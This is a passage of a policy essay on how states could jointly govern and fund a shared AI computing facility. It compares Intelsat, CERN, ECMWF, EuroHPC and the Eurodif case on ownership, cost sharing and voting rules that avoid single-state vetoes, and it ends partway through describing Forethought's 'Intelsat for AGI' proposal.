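Intelsat's later history shows the risk of equal pricing for a shared AI facility, which would have commercial rivals from its first day. Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service, which worked while it had a near-monopoly. From the 1970s it faced domestic and then regional satellite systems, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over much of its telephone traffic. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and the equal-price rule extended the cuts to poor countries, where it could have charged far more. Rich countries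 lost interest in supporting it, as did the United States after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### A company under public supervision

Intelsat also tried the fifth form in its early years, when a private American company, COMSAT, managed the network under a committee of the member states. COMSAT raised $200 million on the stock market and hired other companies to develop the technology. Forethought treats this as a strength, and the arrangement was quick, since COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the founding agreement existed.

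Congress had created COMSAT, Intelsat's manager, by statute, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. The other members could together block important decisions, which needed votes beyond the US share, but they could never outvote the United States or remove the manager from American jurisdiction. The order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 shows why jurisdiction matters. If a treaty requires a company to serve all members and its own government orders it to stop, the company will almost certainly obey the government. Intelsat's members later moved management into the organisation itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979.

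The nearest current example is the EU's gigafactory programme, though it is based on an EU regulation rather than a treaty. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a private consortium will build and run each site under a hosting agreement with EuroHPC. The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or buy computing time of the same value. Participating states must contribute at least as much, and the consortium funds the rest.

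At each site, a public body made up of the Commission and the paying states must approve certain decisions in advance, including a change of control, the removal of critical assets from the EU, and deals with foreign users that might threaten the EU's interests. The consortium manages everything else. The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes about the hosting agreement.

This is a reasonable way to attract private money without losing control of the site, and it relies on a court that every EU state already obeys. A group with members outside the EU would have to agree on another tribunal and would be wise to put the company's headquarters and parent company in member states.

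### The case for an EU Joint Undertaking

EuroHPC is a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU set it up in 2018 and renewed it in 2021 to run until 31 December 2033, according to Atalayar's *EU boosts European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2021). Representatives of the EU and the participating states sit on its Governing Board, and scientists and companies advise them. EuroHPC owns its most powerful machines, but a host organisation in a member state operates each one. The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, up to half of the total, and the participating states divide the rest.

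The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking has produced working computers. All its operational machines were in the November 2026 ranking of the world's 500 fastest, and Jupiter was in the top ten, according to its *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* recommends the same form for a much larger institution, which would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. Despite the name, the proposal rejects CERN's legal form. The think tank drew up seven requirements. The institution should be able to:

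- hire at competitive salaries;
- take money from the EU, governments and companies;
- develop commercial products;
- share the benefits among those who contribute;
- stay under public control;
- admit like-minded non-EU countries as full members;
- start work soon after the formal proposal.

The think tank then asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing bodies, including CERN, Euratom and EuroHPC. The Good Lobby found that a Joint Undertaking was the best fit because it can combine public and private money, sell products, and set its own terms of employment. It is also quick to set up. EuroHPC, for example, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. The report rules out a treaty organisation mainly because governments would take years to create one.

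The think tank doesn't want to copy EuroHPC exactly. EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require, and it had only 36 staff in 2023 after struggling to recruit specialists. The report also blames an unclear division of work between the board and the director. A new regulation could correct these faults.

The requirement about non-EU countries is harder to meet. The think tank wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, and points out that Britain already takes part in EuroHPC. But taking part in a Joint Undertaking differs from founding a treaty organisation. EuroHPC's supercomputers must be in an EU member state, so Canada could help pay for a machine but could not host one. A non-EU state's voting rights depend on which EU programmes it has joined and what it pays for. Under the gigafactory rules, the EU can also restrict or exclude companies from outside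 the participating states on security grounds, although a country can usually avoid this by signing a cooperation agreement.

More seriously, non-EU states have no say over the EuroHPC regulation. When the EU extended EuroHPC to gigafactories in January 2026, the law needed only a qualified majority of EU governments (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2026). All of them voted in favour, but Britain had no vote. The EU could change the terms of access in the same way after a non-EU state had paid for its share.

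A separate treaty between the EU and each outside partner could reduce this danger. It could fix a minimum amount of computing time and send disputes to neutral arbitrators, and EU law would make it binding on the EU's institutions. For a group of EU states with one or two partners, a Joint Undertaking with such treaties is probably the most practical choice. If Britain, Canada or Japan expects to be an equal founder, a treaty organisation like ECMWF is fairer, even if it takes longer.

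### How long each form took

The available dates suggest that EU law is faster, but the counts do not start at the same stage:

| Founding text or amendment | Start of the count | Entry into force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN convention | Opened for signature 1 July 1953 | 29 September 1954 | 15 months |
| IAEA Statute | Opened for signature 26 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 9 months |
| Intelsat's definitive agreement | Opened for signature 20 August 1971 | February 1973 | About 18 months |
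| ECMWF convention | Closed for signature 11 April 1974 | 1 November 1975 | Nearly 19 months, plus the signing period |
| EuroHPC's gigafactory amendment | Proposed 15 July 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 6 months |

The count for the treaties starts after diplomats had agreed the text, while the count for the EU amendment starts with the Commission's proposal, which the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) dates to July 2025. The real gap is therefore wider. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* includes a message that the physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in 1949, five years before the CERN convention took effect. However, the EU was only amending the rules for a body that already existed.

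Treaties take time to enter into force partly because they set conditions for doing so. CERN's convention had to be ratified by at least seven states, including Switzerland as host, that would together pay at least 75 per cent of the costs. The IAEA's Statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from five named nuclear states. Two of those five, France and Canada, ratified on the day the Statute took effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Series (1957).

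A treaty's conditions for entry into force can give one state a veto before the organisation exists. ECMWF's convention could not take effect until states responsible for 80 per cent of the contributions had ratified it. West Germany's share was 21.12 per cent, so the other 18 countries could reach only 78.88 per cent. France, with 19.75 per cent, could not block it alone. Negotiators can avoid such a veto by setting a threshold that the group can reach without its largest contributor, provided the remaining money would still buy a useful facility.

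Establishing the legal basis quickly doesn't guarantee quick delivery. The gigafactory tender closed on 12 November 2026, and EuroHPC expects to choose the winners by early 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The sites then have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating. The first computing time may therefore arrive in 2028, three years after the EU announced the programme, with the amendment accounting for six months of that time.

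### Starting with an interim agreement

States can also begin work before the main treaty is in force. CERN's founders signed an agreement in February 1952 that set up a council to plan the laboratory. The IAEA's Preparatory Commission came into existence on the day the Statute opened for signature and could borrow money from the UN. These bodies made plans and hired staff but did not run the shared equipment.

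Intelsat operated its satellites under an interim agreement for more than eight years. The United States had the technology and was in a hurry. Its partners considered threatening to build a rival system but knew they could not build one. They accepted terms that gave Washington most of the votes, and in return the agreement required new negotiations, which began in 1969. Under the definitive agreement of 1973, no member could hold more than 40 per cent of the votes, and COMSAT lost its management role.

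The interim agreement was therefore not permanent, but it shaped the definitive one, which had to keep to the same principles and protect the money that members had already invested. The United States also had a reason to make concessions, because it wanted developing countries to join its network and not a Soviet one. The host of a computing facility might have no such reason, and could let the talks drag on while the interim terms continued to favour it.

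Computers also need replacing much sooner than satellite networks. If chips last four years, as the Centre for Future Generations assumes, an eight-year interim agreement would cover two generations of hardware. The founders would have replaced their first machines before they settled the permanent rules.

But a bad bargain can be even harder to change in a permanent treaty. ECMWF's Council unanimously adopted changes to its convention in April 2005, but they took effect only in June 2010 because every member had to accept them in writing. CERN's 1967 amendments took just over three years to take effect for the same reason. States that sign a permanent treaty in a hurry may have to live with its mistakes for longer than Intelsat's members lived with their interim agreement.

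A short interim agreement with a fixed end date seems the better choice for computing. A three-year term would be long enough to test the rules and would end before most of the chips needed replacing. The agreement should specify what happens if the talks fail, for example that the members sell the equipment and divide the proceeds. Otherwise the state hosting the machines would gain most from a failure.

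The members may not need to own anything at this stage. In the gigafactory programme, EuroHPC and 18 EU states are jointly buying computing time from sites that private consortia will build. A wider group could sign a similar contract with existing data centres in two or three member countries and divide the time in proportion to what each member paid. If the members failed to agree on a treaty, each would still have received the computing time it had paid for.

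## Dividing ownership and cost

States that buy computers together have to agree on who owns them and what each state pays, for the first machines and for their replacements. If they rent computing time instead, they can end the arrangement when the contract expires.

### Three patterns of ownership

Shared bodies can divide ownership in three ways, and the differences matter most when members fall out:

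| Pattern | Who can sell the hardware | Who can seize it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation owns everything and members hold shares | The organisation | The host state, or the organisation's creditors if it has no immunity | No member; one that leaves can claim money at most |
| Each member owns its own machines and lends capacity | Each owner | The state where the machine stands, or the owner's creditors | The owner, once its promise to lend runs out |
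| A central body and a group of states co-own each site | The co-owners, on terms agreed in advance | The host state, or a co-owner's creditors up to the value of its part | Neither side alone, though the host may buy the other out |

Intelsat's 1973 rules are an example of the first pattern. Until then, the investors had owned the satellites jointly. Under Intelsat's operating agreement, the organisation became the owner and each investor instead received a financial interest, so an investor that left could claim money but not a satellite. This interest was the investor's percentage share of the depreciated value of Intelsat's assets, minus debts.

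EuroHPC also owns its largest machines outright. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, its Governing Board may sell such a machine, transfer it to the host organisation or scrap it, but no sooner than five years after it passes its acceptance test. A host that takes over the machine pays EuroHPC its remaining value. Five years is a long wait for AI chips, so a computing treaty should let the council sell earlier, while buyers still want them. EU law also bars anyone from seizing EuroHPC's property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice. A new treaty organisation would have to negotiate its own immunity.

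The EU also allows the second pattern. The Council of the European Union's January 2026 amendment lets states offer EuroHPC time on their national machines. They can also offer spare time on their AI factories and gigafactories, but that spare time does not count as a contribution. Lending is quick to arrange, and every state keeps its machines if the group breaks up. However, the borrowers have only a promise, which the owner has little reason to keep when its own users are waiting.

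EuroHPC follows the third pattern for mid-range computers, which it co-owns with public bodies from the host state or a group of states. Once the machine has fully depreciated, EuroHPC's share passes to the host. A hosting agreement quoted in Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples* depreciates the machine evenly over five years. If the host took over EuroHPC's share after three years, it would owe EuroHPC 40 per cent of its contribution to the purchase price. Partners abroad should accept such a clause only if they will have received their computing time before the transfer.

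### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Owning part of a facility does not by itself give a state any of the facility's output. The best-known example is Iran's investment in Eurodif, a company that France and several partners created in 1973 to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the concentration of the isotope that fuels reactors.

When Iran joined, France needed money because it imported all its oil, and oil exporters had quadrupled their prices by January 1974. As Auffant (2022) describes in *Oil for Atoms*, the shah of Iran offered oil in exchange for nuclear reactors, and the French government saw nuclear exports as a way to pay for its oil imports.

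The two governments signed the main agreements on 23 February 1975, according to the judgment of France's Court of Cassation in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Iran lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran also acquired 10 per cent of Eurodif and a right to the same share of its enriched uranium. It held this stake indirectly. According to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40 per cent of a French-Iranian company, Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

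The plant, at Tricastin in southern France, began operating in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran had already stopped telling Eurodif how much uranium it needed and had suspended its payments. In June the new government gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would buy no enriched uranium.

Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and asked a Paris commercial court to freeze the money France owed Iran on the loan, as security for their claims against Iran. The court froze a provisional nine billion francs. It also froze Iran's stake, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* (1986). Iran argued that a foreign state's money was immune, and a Paris appeal court agreed in 1982. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984 and finally decided against Iran in 1989, because the loan had financed a commercial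 activity.

France made a partial repayment of $330 million in November 1986, according to Iran's state news agency, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). A full settlement seemed close in July 1991, when Iran's foreign minister came to Paris to complete it. His last-minute request for enriched uranium stopped the signing, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*.

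The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French companies received compensation, partly through an export insurer. MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) covers a separate arbitration award from that October, which concerned a cancelled power station, not the enrichment plant.

Iran kept its shares but never received any uranium from Eurodif. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to take enriched uranium and no access to the technology. By 2007, France was also withholding Iran's dividends under a UN sanctions resolution.

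Iran received nothing in the 1980s because its new government had stopped ordering and paying after the revolution. The later refusal had more to do with the contract. France held that Iran's right to uranium had expired in 1990, while its shares had no end date, and the 1991 settlement left Iran with only the shares. The effect of sanctions is harder to judge. Western sanctions already applied to Iran in 1991 and may have hardened the French position, but France relied on the expired contract. The UN sanctions came 15 years later and stopped Iran's dividends rather than its uranium.

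The Eurodif case is good evidence that equity is a poor substitute for a delivery right. After 1991 Iran's one-tenth stake brought it dividends and, through Sofidif, a voice on the supervisory board, but no fuel for a reactor. Iran goes too far when it uses the episode to argue that foreign suppliers are unreliable, because Iran withdrew first and Eurodif did supply its other partners.

A computing treaty should therefore attach a stated amount of computing time to each share for as long as the share lasts. It should also cover members that stop using their time for a few years and then want it back. The EU can do the reverse of what Iran did by buying time in the privately owned gigafactories without owning the hardware. Most governments would find this more useful than owning hardware without the right to use it.

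### Paying by income or by use

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom concluded from long-lived shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, that what members pay should bear some relation to what they take, or the arrangement becomes unstable. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this principle to AI.

CERN has lasted for 70 years without following this principle closely. Its convention bases contributions on each state's net national income, averaged over three years, and the Council revises the scale every three years. The Council may cap the percentage that any one state pays towards a programme, and can then change that cap only if no state in the programme votes against the change. The largest economies benefit from the cap, and the other members make up the difference.

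An income scale suits CERN because the laboratory publishes its results, so a state that sends few physicists still gets the knowledge. In a computing facility, the same scale could leave a rich country with few AI developers subsidising a smaller neighbour with many. The scale's effect on power depends on the voting rule. At CERN each state has one vote, so a state whose economy grows pays more but gains no influence. If votes were tied to payments, the fastest-growing economies would gain influence, however little they used the machines.

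Intelsat charged for use and calculated each investor's ownership share from the charges it had owed over the previous six months. It reset the shares every March and whenever a member joined or left. Investors whose shares had grown then paid those whose shares had shrunk, at depreciated book value. Suppose a facility cost $1 billion, has lost $400 million of its value and has no debts. A member whose share rises from 10 to 15 per cent would pay 5 per cent of the remaining $600 million, or $30 million.

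An investor could ask to keep its old share instead of taking a larger one, but only if others volunteered to hold more. The smallest possible share was 0.05 per cent, so even a country that made no calls could be a member at little cost.

The method gradually moved influence away from the founders. Under the 1964 interim agreement, the United States started with a 60.1 per cent share, based on estimated telephone traffic. Forethought explains that the founders' shares shrank as new members joined, but newcomers together could hold no more than 17 per cent. The American share therefore could not fall below 50.5 per cent. The 1973 rules set no such floor and based shares on actual traffic.

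Basing votes on use is riskier for a computing cluster. When a cluster is full, one member can use more only if another uses less. If the council allots time by majority vote, a majority could give itself more time this year and so hold more votes next year. The treaty could prevent this by crediting every member with its guaranteed time, even when the council has given some of that time to someone else.

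### Negotiated shares and the LUMI supercomputers

EuroHPC's members negotiate how to split the cost of each machine. The EU pays up to half for the largest computers and up to 35 per cent for mid-range ones, and the states that want the machine pay the rest. For gigafactories, EU states must commit their money before EuroHPC invites bids, so the other states know who will pay before anyone chooses a site.

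EuroHPC owns LUMI, for example, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, and a consortium of eleven countries hosts it. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, half the capacity belongs to EuroHPC and the countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. Sweden contributed about 3.5 per cent of the funding, and its researchers get a corresponding share of the machine, according to NAISS's *LUMI Sweden*. Countries can also join late, as the Netherlands did when it became the consortium's eleventh member.

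These shares last only as long as the machine. LUMI's planned life ends in 2027, and a new computer in the same data centre, LUMI-AI, will eventually replace it. EuroHPC has signed a €387.8 million hardware contract for LUMI-AI, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). The LUMI-AI consortium consists of Finland, Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Poland and Czechia. Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland belong to the LUMI consortium but not to the new one. Their researchers may still be able to apply for time from EuroHPC's half, but their governments will have no national share to allocate.

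Norway is paying €20.4 million of a total budget of more than €612 million, which gives it just over 3 per cent of LUMI-AI. LUMI-AI should have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI work, so Norway's share will equal about 30 per cent of LUMI's capacity. By the same measure, Sweden's 3.5 per cent of LUMI equals about a third of 1 per cent of LUMI-AI.

Negotiated shares are easy to understand, and no state has to commit to a machine it may not want. But power goes to whichever governments have money ready when the old machine wears out. A state in a budget crisis can lose its place without breaking any rule.

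### Contributions in kind

Some members will want to contribute land, buildings, electricity or staff instead of cash. EuroHPC values these in-kind contributions at cost, using the contributor's normal accounting rules. An independent auditor certifies the figure, and EuroHPC can check the method if it has doubts. Auditors can verify costs more easily than market value, but an expensive building may be worth little to the other members.

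Buildings also last much longer than chips, which can shift power towards the host. Suppose the host provides a building worth $300 million with a 20-year life, and its partners buy $700 million of chips with a four-year life. The host starts with 30 per cent of the total value. After three years the building is still worth $255 million and the chips only $175 million, so the host's share has risen to 59 per cent without any further payment. The treaty should require separate accounts for buildings and chips, and only the chip account should determine computing time.

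The host's gains should count against its contribution. A French Senate report on the Eurodif plant, which cost 15 billion francs, found that French companies had received 75 per cent of the orders. If the plant had been built in Italy, France's orders and the related tax revenue would probably have been more than a third lower.

### Paying for the next machine

A cluster needs new chips about every four years, so members have to start planning for the second machine as soon as they have bought the first. They could pay into a reserve each year, which would take $250 million a year for a $1 billion machine. Members would then pay $2 billion over the first four years, half of it for a machine that does not yet exist, and finance ministries may object.

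Intelsat set its charges high enough to cover depreciation, paid that money back to the investors instead of saving it, and asked them for new capital when it needed more satellites. To limit these demands, the operating agreement put a $500 million ceiling on the investors' net capital and Intelsat's outstanding commitments. The board could exceed the ceiling by only 10 per cent without the investors' approval. The investors kept control of their money, but Intelsat depended on further payments from them for each new satellite.

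A reserve seems safer for computing, because the organisation would learn of a missed payment years before it had to order chips. The reserve would have to be held where the host's courts could not easily freeze it in the way the Paris court froze the repayments to Iran.

Even a full reserve would not keep a facility at the frontier. At the Oxford blueprint's growth rate, the hardware for a leading cluster would cost about 13 times as much after four years. Another $1 billion would then buy better chips but a much smaller fraction of a leading cluster. The founders should therefore promise a level of spending rather than a place among the world's largest computers.

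Upgrading the old machine is cheaper, but EuroHPC allows only one upgrade per machine, costing no more than 30 per cent of the original purchase price. If an upgrade adds capacity, the EU receives extra computing time in proportion to what it paid for the upgrade.

The invented states of Arden, Belmar and Corrin illustrate what happens when a member pays for the first machine but not the second. They buy a $1 billion machine with a four-year life, and Corrin pays $250 million. Two years later, Arden and Belmar spend another $1 billion on a second machine that does three times as much work. Corrin cannot afford to join them. The first machine now has a book value of $500 million, so Corrin's quarter is worth $125 million.

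Corrin's computing power then depends on how the treaty calculates shares. The table gives it as a percentage of the first machine's capacity:

| Basis for Corrin's share | Start of year 3, both machines running | Start of year 5, first machine retired |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 25 per cent | 100 | 75 |
| All payments to date ($250 million of $2 billion) | 50 | 37.5 |
| Current book value ($125 million of $1.5 billion in year 3) | 33 | 0 |
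| Separate shares in each machine | 25 | 0 |

Corrin paid for a quarter of the first machine, and only separate shares give it exactly that. Fixed shares would give it four times as much, and Arden and Belmar would be foolish to buy the second machine on those terms. Shares based on book value come close but still give Corrin too much, because a dollar spent on the newer machine buys more computing power.

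Separate shares are therefore the best basis for allocating computing time, although they leave Corrin with nothing from year 5. The treaty could soften this by letting Corrin buy into the second machine late. After one year that machine would have a book value of $750 million, so a quarter share would cost $187.5 million. The treaty should add a premium to that price, because otherwise members would have a reason to let others buy each new machine and join a year later at a discount.

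## Writing voting rules that no single state can block

A state that pays for 30 per cent of a facility will usually expect about 30 per cent of the votes. The threshold, which is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass, determines whether that state can block decisions on its own. If negotiators settle the shares and the threshold separately, they can create a veto by accident.

### The blocking test

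Suppose a proposal needs at least a share *q* of all the votes, and one state holds a share *w*. If that state votes no, the others can muster at most 1 − *w*. The proposal fails if this is less than *q*, so the state can block alone when

*w* > 1 − *q*

With a two-thirds threshold, a state needs more than a third of the votes to block a decision, and with a 75 per cent threshold it needs more than a quarter. If the treaty requires "more than" 75 per cent instead of "at least" 75 per cent, a state with exactly a quarter can block too.

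The same test works for groups. Suppose ten states hold 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 per cent of the votes, and a proposal needs two-thirds to pass. The largest state cannot block it alone, because the other nine hold 70 per cent. It can block with the 4 per cent state, since they hold 34 per cent between them, but not with just one of the 3 per cent states, since 33 per cent is slightly less than a third. The second and third largest states can also block together, with 35 per cent.

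The largest state in this body can block a decision alone if the threshold rises above 70 per cent, for example to 75 per cent. Small states might ask for a higher threshold to protect themselves and end up giving that state a veto.

A state can also gain a veto without paying more. If the 20 per cent state leaves and the others keep their relative sizes, the largest state's share rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent, which is enough to block a vote that needs a two-thirds majority. A treaty that passes the test when signed may therefore fail it a few years later.

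### Vote share and influence

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures influence by how often a state is critical to passing a proposal. In a combination of states with enough votes to pass a proposal, a state is critical if the proposal would fail if that state changed sides. A state's index is the number of combinations in which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all states.

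The three invented states show how far the two can diverge. Arden has 45 per cent of the votes, Belmar 30 and Corrin 25:

| Threshold | Combinations that can pass a proposal | Arden's index | Belmar's index | Corrin's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Any two states, or all three | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| At least two-thirds | Arden with either partner, or all three | 60% | 20% | 20% |
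| At least 75 per cent | Arden with Belmar, or all three | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Under a simple majority, Arden's extra votes give it no extra power, because any two states can outvote the third. With a two-thirds threshold, Arden has a veto. At 75 per cent, Arden and Belmar each have one, and Corrin, which pays for a quarter of the facility, can never change a result.

These distortions are largest in small groups. In the ten-member body with a two-thirds threshold, the index is 31 per cent for the largest state, 22 per cent for the second largest and 2 per cent for the smallest, all close to their vote shares.

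But the index can mislead negotiators looking for vetoes. When the threshold in the ten-member body rises to 75 per cent, the largest state gains a veto, yet its index falls to 26 per cent. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of states, 242 can pass a proposal at a two-thirds threshold, but only 141 can at 75 per cent. Fewer of those 141 have votes to spare, so the smaller partners become critical more often too. The index also ignores alliances, because it treats every combination as equally likely. It is useful for identifying members like Corrin whose votes are worthless, but the blocking test is the right way to find vetoes.

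### How Intelsat removed the American veto

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, changed its voting rules, and the change is probably the best available lesson in removing a veto. Under the interim agreement of 1964, a committee ran the network and each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs that it paid. The annex printed in the UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States a quota of 61 per cent. Forethought's history of Intelsat gives 60.1 per cent, but 61 fits better with the 17 per cent limit on newcomers' combined shares. If newcomers had taken the full 17 per cent, a US quota of 61 per cent would have fallen to 50.6 per cent, while one of 60.1 per cent would have fallen to less than half.

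The United States held 61 per cent of the committee's votes, so it could pass ordinary decisions alone, since these needed only a majority of the votes cast. For fourteen other kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, charges and the choice of satellite, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points, which meant 73.5 per cent. The other members together had 39 per cent, so nothing could pass if the United States opposed it. They also could not hold a meeting without the United States, because the quorum was the largest member's vote plus 8.5 points.

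The 12.5-point rule gave the allies some protection. The European members held 30.5 points. If they all opposed a plan, the United States could add only the 8.5 points of Canada, Australia and Japan to its own, and the plan would fail. But for some decisions about the first satellites, such as contracts and launches, the required margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that many, so Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them if all three sided with the United States.

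Intelsat's definitive agreement of 1973 replaced the committee with a Board of Governors of about 20 members, plus up to five governors for regional groups of small investors. Article IX based each governor's votes on the investor's use of the satellites but left out most domestic traffic, so a large country could not increase its votes simply by routing more of its internal calls by satellite.

The new 40 per cent cap, with any excess divided equally among the other governors, would not alone have removed the largest member's veto. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, and if one governor held 40 per cent, the others together held only 60 per cent.

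The drafters removed the veto by adding a second way to pass a proposal. The board could adopt it in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted in favour, with at least two-thirds of the total votes between them; or
- all the governors but three voted in favour, however few votes they had.

On a board of 20, any 17 governors could therefore overrule the other three, even if the United States was one of them. To block a proposal, the United States needed three other governors on its side, though they could be the three smallest. The requirement of four supporters in the first route stopped the three largest investors from deciding for everyone.

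The normal quorum was a majority of the governors with two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 per cent of the votes could have blocked a meeting by staying away. To prevent this, Article IX also let the board meet if all but three governors attended, however many votes they held.

A member might still have tried to obstruct a decision by arguing about which rule applied. On procedural questions, each governor had one vote and a simple majority was enough. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural. Two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule him, again with one vote each, so a large investor's extra votes did not count.

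It is hard to say how much these rules changed Intelsat's decisions. Under both agreements, members were to seek unanimity first, and Forethought reports that the interim committee took most of its decisions unanimously. But governments that know they would lose a vote have a reason to settle beforehand, so a voting rule may affect decisions even when no vote is held. The rules also did not constrain a large member with three dependable allies. The host of a computing facility might find such allies among members that rely on it for chips, electricity or defence.

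### One state, one vote

CERN avoids single-state vetoes by giving every member one vote. Under the CERN convention, the Council takes most decisions by a simple majority of the states represented and voting, and adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority. When at least three states vote, no single state can block a decision at either threshold.

Equal votes are harder to accept when contributions differ widely. In the ten-member body, a two-thirds majority is seven states. The seven smallest contributors pay 35 per cent of the costs, yet they could adopt a budget against the votes of the three that pay the other 65 per cent. The four smallest, which pay 12 per cent, could block a budget.

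CERN reduces this problem by generally letting only the states in a programme vote on its details. Some larger decisions, such as changing the definition of a programme, need the approval of two-thirds of all member states and two-thirds of the participating states. A computing treaty could similarly stop members from voting on a machine they have not paid for.

### ECMWF's double majority

ECMWF, the European weather centre, gives each state one vote but protects the states that pay most. Its Council needs a double majority to approve the annual budget and expensive equipment, meaning that two-thirds of the member states must vote in favour and those states must together provide at least two-thirds of the contributions.

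Under this rule, a state can block a decision alone only if it pays more than a third of the budget. On the founding scale of contributions, any two of West Germany, France and Britain could have blocked together, but West Germany and Italy, with a combined 32.87 per cent, could not. The drafters set that scale only for bringing the convention into force, and the Council now revises contributions every three years.

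The member states later extended the double majority to the Centre's four-year programme, which includes a spending ceiling and had previously needed the approval of only two-thirds of states (UK government, *Amendments to the Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*, 2006). This gave the large contributors protection over long-term spending as well as the annual budget.

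For a computing facility, the double majority is fairer than one state, one vote, but it makes blocking easier. In the ten-member body, the four smallest states could still block a budget because of their number, and the largest state and the state contributing 4 per cent could together block it because of their combined share of contributions. The rule suits a group that would rather miss some good decisions than force costs on unwilling members.

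### The EU Council and EuroHPC

The EU Council, where national ministers adopt laws, uses a different double majority for most of its decisions. A proposal from the European Commission needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, which is 15 out of 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Every state has far less than 35 per cent of the population, so none can block a proposal alone. But Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half, so the population test alone would let them block any law.

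The EU treaties prevent this by requiring at least four states to block a proposal. If only three vote against it, it passes even if its supporters represent less than 65 per cent of the population. Intelsat's second route has the same effect, because a proposal passes if all but three members support it.

EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, adopted the 55 and 65 per cent figures without the four-state rule. The January 2026 amendment by the Council of the European Union applies them when the Governing Board selects gigafactories, sets the terms of the EU's computing time or approves joint contracts for chips. The EU, represented by the Commission, holds half the votes and must be part of every majority, so it has a veto. Participating EU member states hold the other half. Non-EU participants have no vote on these questions, which is another reason for a country like Britain or Canada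 to want a separate treaty.

A different rule covers the board's decisions about the public body that supervises each gigafactory. The participating states have votes in proportion to the money they have committed to that site, and a decision needs at least 75 per cent of all votes, including those of absent members. The amendment does not specify whether the EU holds half of the votes here too. If it does, a state that provides more than half of the national money has over 25 per cent of all votes and can block a decision alone. Since EU states commit money to sites on their own territory, the host will often provide that much, and would then have a legal veto as well as physical control of the site.

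The table compares the main rules:

| Body | What an important decision needs | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | The largest member's vote plus 12.5 points | The United States |
| Intelsat, 1973 | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | Nobody |
| CERN budget | Two-thirds of states voting | Nobody |
| ECMWF budget | Two-thirds of states, with two-thirds of contributions | A state that pays more than a third |
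| EU Council | 55 per cent of states, with 65 per cent of population; at least four states to block | Nobody |
| EuroHPC, choice of gigafactories | The EU, plus 55 per cent of participating EU states with 65 per cent of their population | The EU |
| EuroHPC, supervision of one gigafactory | 75 per cent of all votes | Probably the EU and any state that pays more than half of the national share |

### "Intelsat for AGI"

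Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed proposal to reuse Intelsat's rules for AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is far more ambitious than a shared computing facility because it would create an international project with a monopoly on training the most capable models. Its author describes it as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong.

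The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Votes would follow equity, which the project would divide as follows:

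- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own;
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

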